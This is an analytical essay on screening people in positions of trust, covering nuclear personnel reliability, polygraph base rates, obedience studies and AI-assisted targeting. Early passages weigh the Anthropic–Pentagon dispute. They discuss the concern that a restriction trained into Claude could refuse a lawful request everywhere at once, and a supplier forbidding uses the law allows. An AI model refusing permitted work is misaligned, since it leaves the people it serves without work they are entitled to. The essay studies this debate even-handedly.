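These last two points are weaker than they look. A defense secretary can reasonably consider a product essential and still worry that its supplier will limit its use. Michael's email is also consistent with the D.C. majority's explanation, because if the danger lay in the contract term, a new contract would remove it. But the government told Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract said. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have addressed that fear, so the government's two explanations are hard to reconcile.

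The two courts also give very different impressions of the evidence that Claude might fail. The blocked requests that Lin describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The incident involving a military operation was a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to another software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal, moral or within Claude's abilities. Anthropic did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

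According to Lin, there is little evidence that Claude would let down a commander. But the D.C. Circuit was asking whether the Pentagon had enough support for its prediction, not whether the prediction was right. Military planners often have to act on possibilities, and many would worry if a supplier's executive asked a question during an operation.

Both rulings can stand for now. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from someone else.

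### A refusing supplier and a refusing officer

Captain Tilley lost his missile duties because his commanders thought he would insist on agreeing with a launch before carrying it out. Michael similarly complained in his memo that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Tilley denied setting such a condition, while Anthropic openly insisted on its two prohibitions. But in both cases, officials treated conditional willingness to cooperate as a sign of general unreliability.

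Neither the man nor the company had hidden anything. A company planning to sabotage Claude would have good reason to sign the "all lawful uses" clause and keep its access, just as a missile trainee with secret doubts could sign the promise to launch. An open refusal is therefore poor evidence of sabotage, although it is good evidence that the supplier will not do everything the buyer wants.

A buyer is entitled to care whether a supplier might refuse. An army can reject trucks whose manufacturer forbids driving them into battle, without having to show that the manufacturer is disloyal. Anthropic's executives were unelected. The company had sworn no oath, had no legal duty to refuse anything, and was claiming a right to forbid uses that the law might allow. In this respect it resembled an officer who chooses which lawful orders to follow more than one who refuses to fire on shipwrecked sailors.

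Anthropic's best answer is that it could not wait and refuse only illegal uses, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. It knows even less about a particular strike than a missile officer knows about a launch, so it could object effectively only while negotiating the contract. Limits set in advance are also easier on commanders than a refusal in the middle of an operation, since the Pentagon can find another supplier before it needs one. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

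The Pentagon also replied that declining to renew Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude from products that other contractors sell to the military, a problem the 2018 law addresses. Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules seemed able to handle subcontractors, and Michael's memo did not mention the issue. Still, Claude's presence in other contractors' products is the Pentagon's best reason for doing more than letting its own contract end.

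Part of Anthropic's objection was also technical. An engineer who warns that a missile's guidance system is too inaccurate is giving useful advice, and it would be strange to call the engineer a security risk. But the Pentagon runs its own tests of Claude, and it could hear the warning and still decide the risk was acceptable.

Software also differs from officers in a way that supports the government's case. A few reluctant missile officers would not stop most crews from launching, but a restriction trained into an AI model is in every copy, so the same request could fail everywhere at once. Commanders can't interview the model about what it might refuse or pair it with a more willing one. This is a serious reason to test any AI model before relying on it, but it applies to other suppliers' models as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic's two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and it had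 no technical means of enforcing them. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Like the judge in Tilley's case, Lin separated exclusion from punishment. She let the Pentagon choose another supplier but did not let it punish Anthropic throughout the economy. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

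Other companies will notice even the narrower exclusion. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. A supplier with similar concerns might now keep them to itself. The Pentagon could end up buying only from companies that set no limits of their own, through ordinary purchasing decisions that no court would question.

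Lin's ruling offers little help to an officer in the same position. Courts give the government more room to restrict speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin held that Trump and Hegseth went far beyond what a customer does when they tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole government and from private companies. She added that Anthropic would also have won under the test that gives the government more room, but a commander who quietly transfers a major does nothing comparable to their actions. The government could also use the D.C. majority's reasoning against the major, arguing that if refusing a contract term is not speech, neither is declining an assignment, however carefully she explains why.

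## How well can screening identify the unstable, the disloyal or the potential refuser?

People in positions of trust seldom reveal what they might do, so the officials who vet them have to predict it. They can often spot instability, which is fairly common and tends to leave evidence. Spies are much harder to find because they are very rare and work hard to seem normal. Whether someone would refuse an order depends so heavily on the circumstances that people are bad at predicting even their own behavior.

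### Who lost their certification

Commanders decertified about 66,000 people from the PRP between 1975 and 1990, according to Abrams. The yearly number fell from a peak of 5,797 in 1978 (5 percent of everyone in the program) to 1,900 in 1990 (2.9 percent).

| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
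| Court-martial, conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 11% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

Abrams attributed most of the fall to drug testing and a zero-tolerance policy that the armed forces adopted in 1981. In a 1980 survey, 27 percent of service members had used drugs in the previous 30 days. By 1988, only 9 percent had used any in the previous year. A urine test is a good screen because it detects drugs whatever the person says, and it may deter people who expect to be tested. Commanders had no comparable test for psychiatric and behavioral problems, which accounted for 24 percent of decertifications in 1975 and 27 percent in 1990.

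Mental illness was at least common enough to be worth looking for. Abrams cites a study of 11,000 Navy enlistees in which 8.7 percent received a psychiatric discharge during their first enlistment.

The decertification figures cannot show how many unstable people the program missed. Everyone decertified had passed the initial screening, and either developed a problem later or already had one that the screening overlooked. Commanders removed 1,900 people in 1991, some of them only for a poor attitude. Abrams inferred that year that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time, but the number who stayed could have been much higher or lower.

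### Cases the program missed

Several of the people the program missed served at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where 1,024 people held PRP certification. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower there. For weeks he had talked about suicide and stuck a needle and thread into his arms. He had also said he was the reincarnation of a soldier who died in Vietnam, but nobody had reported any of this behavior.

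That July, Tommy Metcalf suffocated an elderly couple in their home after answering an advertisement they had placed. Metcalf was a fire-control technician on the submarine *Alaska* and one of the crew members who would carry out an order to fire its 24 Trident missiles. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no problems with his screening.

In January 1990 Shyam Drizpaul, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*, shot dead two crewmates and a pawnshop clerk, then killed himself. The Navy later learned that people knew him as a heavy drinker who carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors. A lawyer for Drizpaul's family disputed this account of the killings and argued that he too had been murdered.

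Better reporting might have got Jelly and Drizpaul off duty in time, because their colleagues had a lot to report. Metcalf would probably have been harder to catch, because his file, if the Navy's review was right, looked like any other reliable technician's. Abrams wrote about Bangor because so much had gone wrong there, so these cases are weak evidence of how often such things happened elsewhere.

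Some commanders also kept people they knew to be unfit. In 1969 an Air Force major left three men with dangerous psychiatric problems on nuclear security duty because he was short of staff. Congressional investigators found in 1982 that 23 alleged drug users in an Army missile battalion had stayed in the PRP because nobody had hard evidence against them. Better tests would have supplied that evidence, but they would not have relieved the major's staff shortage.

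### The cheating at Malmstrom

Reporting by colleagues failed on a larger scale at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. *9 nuclear missile wing leaders fired; commander resigns* (Harper, 2014) reports that in 2013, agents investigating suspected drug use found material from proficiency tests on missile officers' phones. The cheating inquiry that followed implicated about half of the launch officers at the base. *ICBM FORCE LEADERS REMOVED FROM COMMAND IN CHEATING SCANDAL* (Jacobson, 2014) gives a final count of 79 who had cheated or had known and kept quiet.

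These officers were all in the PRP and had a duty to report on one another, but the Air Force found out by accident. PBS reported that an official review had rated the nuclear force thoroughly professional in 2013.

Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James blamed the system as well as the cheats. Garamone quotes her in *Air Force officials address systemic problems in ICBM force* as saying that the need for perfection had created "a climate of undue stress and fear" and that the system could be very punitive. Air Force investigators found that commanders had demanded high scores while tacitly condoning rule-bending, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. An independent review for the Department of Defense (2014) found a similar "drive for micro-perfection" throughout the nuclear forces. It described the PRP as a burdensome, largely administrative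 exercise that had begun to detract from the mission.

Most of this criticism concerned tests, inspections and paperwork, but people who fear punishment for a wrong answer will probably also hesitate to admit that they are drinking or not sleeping. The PRP's rules gave them another reason to hesitate, because a commander who received information that even appeared to justify decertification had to decertify the person temporarily at once. The Pentagon dropped that procedure after the 2014 reviews, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise*. The change should make it less risky to admit a minor problem, but it does not help someone whose commander considers the problem serious.

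Reporting a friend for cheating requires some of the same independence as refusing a bad order. A missile force that selects against that independence may therefore receive fewer reports about its unstable members.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1968. Abrams noted in 1986 that Walker had a high-level clearance and was in the PRP. His spy ring lasted until 1985, so he was evidently stable enough to keep a dangerous secret for 17 years.

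Some agencies try to catch people like Walker with a polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) worked out what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. It assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen innocent employee 90 percent of the time. The council thought real polygraph screening was less accurate.

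The agency has to choose how suspicious a result must look before it counts as a failure:

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

With the strict threshold, the agency catches most of the spies, but only one in 200 people who fail the screening is a spy. With the lenient one, it wrongly accuses few people but misses eight out of ten spies.

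The cause is the base rate, the share of a population that has the trait a screen looks for. The strict test wrongly fails only 16 percent of innocent people, but there are 9,990 of them, so their errors swamp the few correct results. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of spies who fail and *f* the share of innocent people who fail, the number of innocent people accused for each spy caught is

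*f*(1 − *b*) / (*s* × *b*)

Suppose a polygraph catches 80 percent of guilty people but also fails 16 percent of innocent ones. If one employee in 1,000 is guilty, about 200 innocent people fail for every guilty person who does. A failed test is much stronger evidence against criminal suspects, because far more of them are guilty. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, 4,000 guilty people and 800 innocent ones fail, so 83 percent of those who fail are guilty. An investigator who has seen the polygraph work on suspects may therefore expect far too much of it in screening.

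A test that caught eight spies could wrongly fail only about one in 1,250 innocent employees if the agency wanted to accuse no more than one innocent person for each spy caught.

The evidence behind the assumed accuracy is also weak. All 57 studies that the council used to estimate it concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes in which participants knew exactly what they were lying about. A screening question such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information is much vaguer, and an honest person who once made a careless remark may react strongly to it. Some research suggests that truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups or are already under suspicion can show the responses examiners expect of liars. A trained spy may learn to control those responses. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraphs while selling secrets to Moscow.

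The National Research Council did see some uses for the polygraph, since fear of the test may deter people from spying and some people confess during it. But it found no evidence that people confess more readily to an examiner with a working polygraph than to one with a fake they believe is real. It recommended that if agencies use the polygraph at all, they treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

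### What later research has changed

Researchers still disagree about how accurate the polygraph is. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) reviewed the work published since the council's report and concluded that the research had improved little and the report's main findings still stood. However, *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, by Honts, Thurber and Handler, combined 138 datasets and found a strong association between the test's results and actual deception, with an effect size of 0.69. Handler worked for Converus, which sells lie-detection technology.

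Screening would do little better if the optimists were right, because the council's table already assumes a level of accuracy close to what they claim. In a 2026 study, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, the polygraph examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones, after excluding five people, some of whom had tried to beat the test by breathing deeply or moving their fingers. At those rates, screening the council's 10,000 employees would catch about nine of the ten spies and wrongly accuse 1,175 people. The study also used a method that looks for recognition of details only the culprit would know. An agency screening its whole staff cannot use that method because it has no particular crime to ask about.

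A second check could reduce false accusations. If it were as accurate as the strict polygraph test and its errors were independent of the polygraph's, six of the eight spies would fail again, along with about 256 of the 1,598 innocent people. Independence is hard to achieve because a person who is nervous in one interview tends to be nervous in the next. The council found no serious studies of combining checks in this way.

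An agency can also make its screening look more productive by broadening what it counts as a risk, as the loyalty boards did when they looked for ties to listed organizations. Such ties were much more common than spying, so supporters could mistake the number of dismissals for evidence that the program was working.

### What makes people refuse

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he got an answer wrong. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

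Milgram got very different results when he changed the situation. Only 4 of 40 volunteers continued to the end after two people posing as volunteers refused to go on. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, 9 of 40 did. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped with another part of the procedure, 37 of 40 did. The volunteers in each version came from the same area and answered the same kind of advertisement, so personality is unlikely to explain such large differences.

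Later experimenters have found similar obedience under milder conditions. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first demanded to be let out. Of his 40 volunteers, 28 were willing to continue, compared with 33 of 40 in Milgram's version. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues used a shorter series of shocks in Poland and reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 people went to the end. Burger also had some volunteers watch one other person refuse, but this made little difference. Two refusers may be much more persuasive than one, but Burger's design also differed from Milgram's in other ways.

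All these experiments depend on participants believing that the shocks were real, and the psychologist Gina Perry has argued from Milgram's own records that many did not. Those who believed it were more likely to stop. This weakens the claim that most people will torture a stranger when asked, but it adds to the evidence that refusal depends on how people understand the situation.

Personality seems to matter a little. Laurent Bègue and colleagues (2015) questioned 66 people who had earlier taken part in a French version of the experiment, disguised as a television game show. More agreeable and conscientious people had given stronger shocks. The PRP asks for dependable people who get along with others, so commanders may already be favoring obedient people without asking anyone about orders. But the evidence is thin, because the sample was small and contestants on a game show may behave differently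 from officers on duty.

Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) found that personality tests did almost nothing to identify refusers. They asked 149 students in Amsterdam to write to their friends recommending an obviously cruel experiment. About 77 percent obeyed, 14 percent refused, and 9 percent reported the experimenter to an ethics committee. When the researchers described the situation to another group, fewer than 4 percent predicted that they themselves would obey. Job candidates' answers are probably just as unreliable when interviewers ask what they would do.

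### The men who stepped forward at Józefów

Soldiers can't walk out the way laboratory volunteers can, so a case from the Second World War is useful. In July 1942 Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of just under 500 mostly middle-aged men from the Hamburg area, received orders to kill most of the Jews in the Polish town of Józefów. The battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, was visibly upset and offered to excuse any older man who did not feel up to it. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes how one man stepped forward and his captain began to berate him. Trapp cut the captain off, and about a dozen men then came forward. The rest of the battalion shot about 1,500 people that day.

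More men dropped out once the shooting started. Browning estimates that 10 to 20 percent of those assigned to the firing squads asked to be released or found ways to avoid shooting. Most of those who quit spoke later of physical revulsion rather than principle.

It would have been hard to identify these men in advance. A lieutenant who refused from the start explained that he had a prosperous business at home and did not need a police career. A few other men cited their past as Communists or Social Democrats. A political screen might have found the former Communists, but it would not have shown which men would be disgusted by the first killing. The evidence comes largely from interrogations in the 1960s, when former policemen had good reason to say they had avoided shooting.

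Trapp's offer also shows that whether people refuse depends heavily on whether refusal seems possible. The men had only moments to decide, in front of their comrades, and Browning found that many of them did not want to look weak or leave the shooting to the others. Many more might have refused if they had been given a night to think it over in private.

### What American troops say they would do

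Carpenter and Santoso surveyed 818 active-duty American troops between June 13 and June 30, 2025, for *Just follow orders or obey the law* (2025). Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order", another 9 percent did not know, and 2 percent had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025), where both researchers work, reports that the other 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the law even against orders.

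The survey also asked troops to describe an unlawful order in their own words. About a quarter mentioned orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional, and 26 percent mentioned harming civilians. More troops appealed to international law than to American law.

Far fewer were willing to refuse a particular order. When surveyed troops were asked whether they would follow an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent of those who got that question first said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law raised the share willing to refuse an order to do so by 8 percentage points.

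A 13-point change from the order of the questions is a problem for anyone hoping to screen for refusal. The order changed what respondents were thinking about, not their character. An interviewer could get a different answer from the same lieutenant by asking about deterrence first or about the laws of war first, and neither answer would predict what she would do under a real order.

The troops may also overestimate their own courage, as the Amsterdam students did. Some of the troops imagined confronting their superiors, while others thought of asking questions, creating a diversion, going absent or "becoming violently ill". A commander might never recognize the quieter methods as refusal.

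Even so, Carpenter and Santoso found that between a third and a half of the troops said they would refuse to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or bomb a city. If those answers are even roughly right, potential refusers are hundreds of times more common than spies. A screen for them would avoid the polygraph's base-rate problem, but it would remove a large part of the armed forces, including many people who would obey almost every order they received.

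### Could AI do better?

An AI system can read far more than an investigator can, including years of messages, performance reports and social media posts. It should be best at identifying instability, because agencies have many past cases and know how they turned out. Ronald Kessler and colleagues (2015) trained a program on the records of American soldiers who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital. The 5 percent of hospital stays that it rated riskiest accounted for 53 percent of the suicides in the following year. Most of the soldiers it flagged did not kill themselves, but a mistaken flag does much less harm when it leads to extra care than when it ends a career.

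Programs have been much less accurate at judging character from what people write. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) had two versions of ChatGPT estimate people's personality traits from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the users' own questionnaire answers. At that correlation, a guess about whether someone is above or below average on a trait would be right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. Today's models are much more capable and probably do better. But personality traits predict refusal only weakly, so even a perfect reading of someone's personality would leave it largely uncertain whether they would refuse.

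AI has also made lopsided errors when judging whether people are lying. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine (2025) reported that in 12 experiments, AI judges recognized about 86 percent of lies but only about 20 percent of true statements. At those rates, a program screening the council's 10,000 employees would flag about 8,000 innocent people. In some settings, the AI judges instead accepted too many lies as true.

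Software might at least make polygraph results more consistent. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm*, a 2025 paper, says that fatigue and political, regional or religious bias can influence examiners. Computer scoring could reduce those errors, unless the software learned them from examiners' past verdicts. In 2023, *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* tested software on real examinations of job applicants and employees. The software caught mistakes in old records, and its results suggested that examiners had been wrong at least 1.5 percent of the time. But it was only about as accurate as a similar project 20 years earlier. The developers thought that adding the examiner's identity, the employee's job, the wind and geomagnetic storms might improve its predictions. If the examiner's identity does help, the software is probably learning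 about examiners as well as about lying.

The lack of good examples will probably remain a problem even as models improve. Agencies know of few spies, and only those who got caught. They have even fewer records of people refusing unlawful orders. They do have records of people who lost their posts for a poor attitude or for voicing doubts. A program trained on those records would become good at finding people past commanders would have removed, and its users could easily believe it was detecting unreliability.

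### Doubters who identify themselves

Instability is the easiest of these traits to detect, particularly when it involves drugs or alcohol. Even so, the program missed Metcalf. Screening everyone is a much less effective way to detect espionage, and agencies do better when they have a specific lead, such as the decrypted message that led the FBI to Judith Coplon. Nobody has shown that any test can predict who will refuse an unlawful order.

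An agency doesn't need a test to find people who have said they might refuse, as Hering, VanderMolen and Tilley did. If it wanted to remove them, it would only have to keep a list. AI could add people who confided their doubts in a work chat or an online post, because finding a sentence about refusing orders is much easier than predicting a refusal.

A statement of doubt is poor evidence of what someone will do. Many of Milgram's volunteers protested repeatedly but went on giving shocks. Most potential refusers also never voice their doubts. The Air Force discharged about seven missile officers a year for moral doubts in the early 1980s, while 31 percent of troops who were asked the nuclear question first in 2025 did not say they would obey. Fewer missile officers may have such doubts, because they chose or accepted the job, but the gap is very large. A commander who removes everyone who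 speaks up will therefore lose some officers who would have obeyed and keep many who might refuse.

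## What does removing potential refusers do to a human check on automated force?

The effect of removing potential refusers depends on how many people must agree before a weapon fires and how easily a commander can replace someone who says no. An army can remove a handful of doubters and still have many left, but a small group that approves air strikes may have none after losing one.

### Who approves a strike today

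In the war with Iran that began on February 28, 2026, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program built by the company Palantir, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how it works. The program puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map. AI models pick out possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes. A user selects one and compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by time, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

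Analysts check the AI's labels, other staff match weapons to targets, and military lawyers, called judge advocates, give advice. The commander is responsible for the decision and can overrule an analyst or lawyer who objects, so strictly speaking, only the commander holds an approval position.

These people need PRP certification only if the weapon is nuclear. But Maven runs on classified networks, so they all need at least a Secret clearance, and analysts who work with intercepted communications normally need Top Secret with extra access. Anyone who can revoke their clearances can therefore remove them from these jobs.

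Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reported hitting 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war and more than 13,000 by April 9, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare*. That is an average of one every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four and a half minutes over the whole period. Individual approvers probably had longer, since planners can prepare targets before a war and several teams can work at once. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that it is unclear how far the military relied on Maven and similar tools.

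Officials insist that people remain in charge. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that humans always make the final decision. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Experts cited in Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* fear that human oversight is becoming a rubber stamp. The officials and the experts could both be right, because a person can make the final decision without having time to question what the screen shows.

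Fewer people now see each file. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of the most efficient American targeting cell of the Iraq war, which had relied on more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 were not judging strikes. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Maven project, estimated that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data. But someone who assembles a file by hand also reads it, and may notice an error such as a clinic labeled as a warehouse. Lyngaas adds that the growing volume of data also required more people to review targets, so the number of reviewers has not necessarily fallen along with the number of analysts.

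On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed well over a hundred people, most of them children. Newsweek wrote in November that press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Nothing suggests that the commander knew the building was a school. Even a very conscientious approver would have needed better information to prevent the strike. If the reports of ignored warnings are right, somebody had doubts but either lacked the authority to stop the strike or could not get the attention of the person who had it.

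### What the Pentagon's rules require

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, whose current published version dates from 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Tan points out that this phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

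The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires top officials to approve most of these weapons before development and again before troops receive them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains. The officials are the under secretaries for policy, research and acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and three of the four take part at each stage. The deputy defense secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need, according to Breaking Defense (2023). CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", meaning someone who approves each attack, though many people believe otherwise.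 The directive also does not cover the CIA, which has its own history of drone strikes, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes.

These four officials approve types of weapon, not individual strikes. The president nominates all of them and can choose people who share his views, which is how civilian control is supposed to work. One of them is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, who wrote the memo that treated Anthropic's refusal as a security risk. Officials chosen this way probably won't often say no to the president.

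The review may also miss programs like Maven, which finds targets but is not itself a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. When the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* appeared, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any of the most advanced AI models in autonomous weapons.

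In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5 to update its 2023 directive. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in June how he would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced human judgment. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defense bill that would write the 2023 directive into law. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the Senate proposals' prospects as uncertain.

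NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the Senate provisions, as saying that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm." But it reports that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like. The Pentagon can meet a legal requirement for a person at the controls by choosing someone who never objects.

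Trump's memorandum also makes the people in the chain of command more important as a check. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. If that works, only officials and troops will still be able to refuse. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of people exercising authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". An officer who refused an unlawful strike could cite those words, though under its last section the memorandum gives nobody enforceable rights.

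The way strikes are approved may also be changing. Bloomberg reported in June that the military had approved a new targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an account of that report by the software company SoftwareSeni, describes commanders who supervise strikes that AI initiates and may have only seconds to veto one. This may overstate the change, because the doctrine is still secret and may treat such strikes only as a possibility. But if the description is right, strikes would go ahead unless someone objected, so a person who froze or walked out of the room would no longer stop one by withholding consent.

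### How refusers disappear

The simplest way to remove potential refusers is to reject them at entry. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders planned to instruct the services on robotics career fields by December 4 and to send Trump their choice of commander by January 7. The command is supposed to start operating by October 2027. A new career field needs entry standards, and whoever writes them will influence who operates automated weapons for many years. Nothing published so far suggests that applicants will be asked about orders, but the command could borrow the PRP's vague requirement of a "positive attitude".

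Reassignment comes later and is even easier. A commander can move a major who has doubts to a logistics office at the same rank, and courts will rarely examine the reason.

Other refusers exclude themselves. Google was an early partner in the Maven project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir took over, and the project grew into the system the military used in Iran. The protesters avoided taking part, as they had asked, but they also left the work to people with fewer objections, without any official having to reject anyone. A drone pilot or analyst who is willing to carry out lawful strikes may likewise avoid a job where an unlawful order could end in a court-martial.

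Those who stay may keep quiet because they fear for their careers or because they assume, as Lieutenant Colonel Nelson did at Gifford's hearing, that somebody better informed has already checked. An AI label makes that assumption easier, since an analyst can believe that the software checked the target, while the commander trusts that the analyst checked the software.

The loss is hardest to measure when people stay but keep their objections to themselves. Researchers can use personnel records to count the people a commander transferred, but not those who approved a strike they thought was wrong.

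### The Unit 8200 letter

Forty-three reservists of Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence branch, published a letter in September 2014 telling Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the army and military intelligence that they refused to take part in actions against Palestinians. They objected to spying on people who had no connection to violence. They said the unit collected private details, such as a person's sexual orientation or medical problems, which Israel could use to pressure Palestinians into becoming informers.

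The army replied that it had no record of the specific abuses in the letter and questioned why the signers had gone to the press instead of to their commanders. Its spokesman promised disciplinary action. Moshe Ya'alon, the defense minister, accused the signers of helping a campaign to delegitimize Israel. About 200 other reservists from the unit signed a letter condemning the refusal. In January 2015 the army dismissed the 43 from reserve service.

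The army had a reasonable case for dismissing the signers. They had refused a whole category of work rather than one clearly illegal order, and some of that work might have prevented bombings. An intelligence unit can't easily plan around people who will do only part of the job. But the dismissals also removed the people most willing to object publicly, and everyone who remained could see what had happened to them.

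Unit 8200 later worked on AI targeting. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking information. After 2015 none of the 43 was in a position to object to Lavender, though nobody can know whether any of them would have objected, or would even have worked on it.

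### Five approvers and a screen

A simple calculation shows how quickly screening can weaken a small group. Suppose five approvers must all consent to a strike, and 10 percent of the candidates for these posts would refuse a plainly unlawful order. If *p* is the share who would refuse and *n* the number of approvers, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Even if nine out of ten candidates would approve the order, a group of five approvers has a 41 percent chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one whose refusal would stop it.

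Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates would refuse, and an official introduces a screen that removes 80 percent of these potential refusers and wrongly rejects 20 percent of everyone else. The screen leaves 20 refusers and 720 others, so only one in 37 would refuse. A second screen with the same accuracy leaves 4 refusers and 576 others.

| | Refusers among those left | Chance that at least one of five refuses | Candidates needed for five posts |
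|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 1 in 10 | 41% | 5 |
| One screen | 1 in 37 | 13% | 7 |
| Two screens | 1 in 145 | 3% | 9 |

If a screen removes a share *s* of refusers and a share *f* of the others, it multiplies the odds that a remaining candidate would refuse by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). Here, each screen multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter.

The figures are invented, though 10 percent is not far from the share who refused in the Amsterdam experiment or dropped out at Józefów. The screen's assumed accuracy is much less realistic, since nobody has shown that any test can predict refusal. If the screen caught only 40 percent of refusers, the chance of a refusal would fall from 41 percent to 33 percent. A screen that rejected refusers and others at the same rate would not change that chance.

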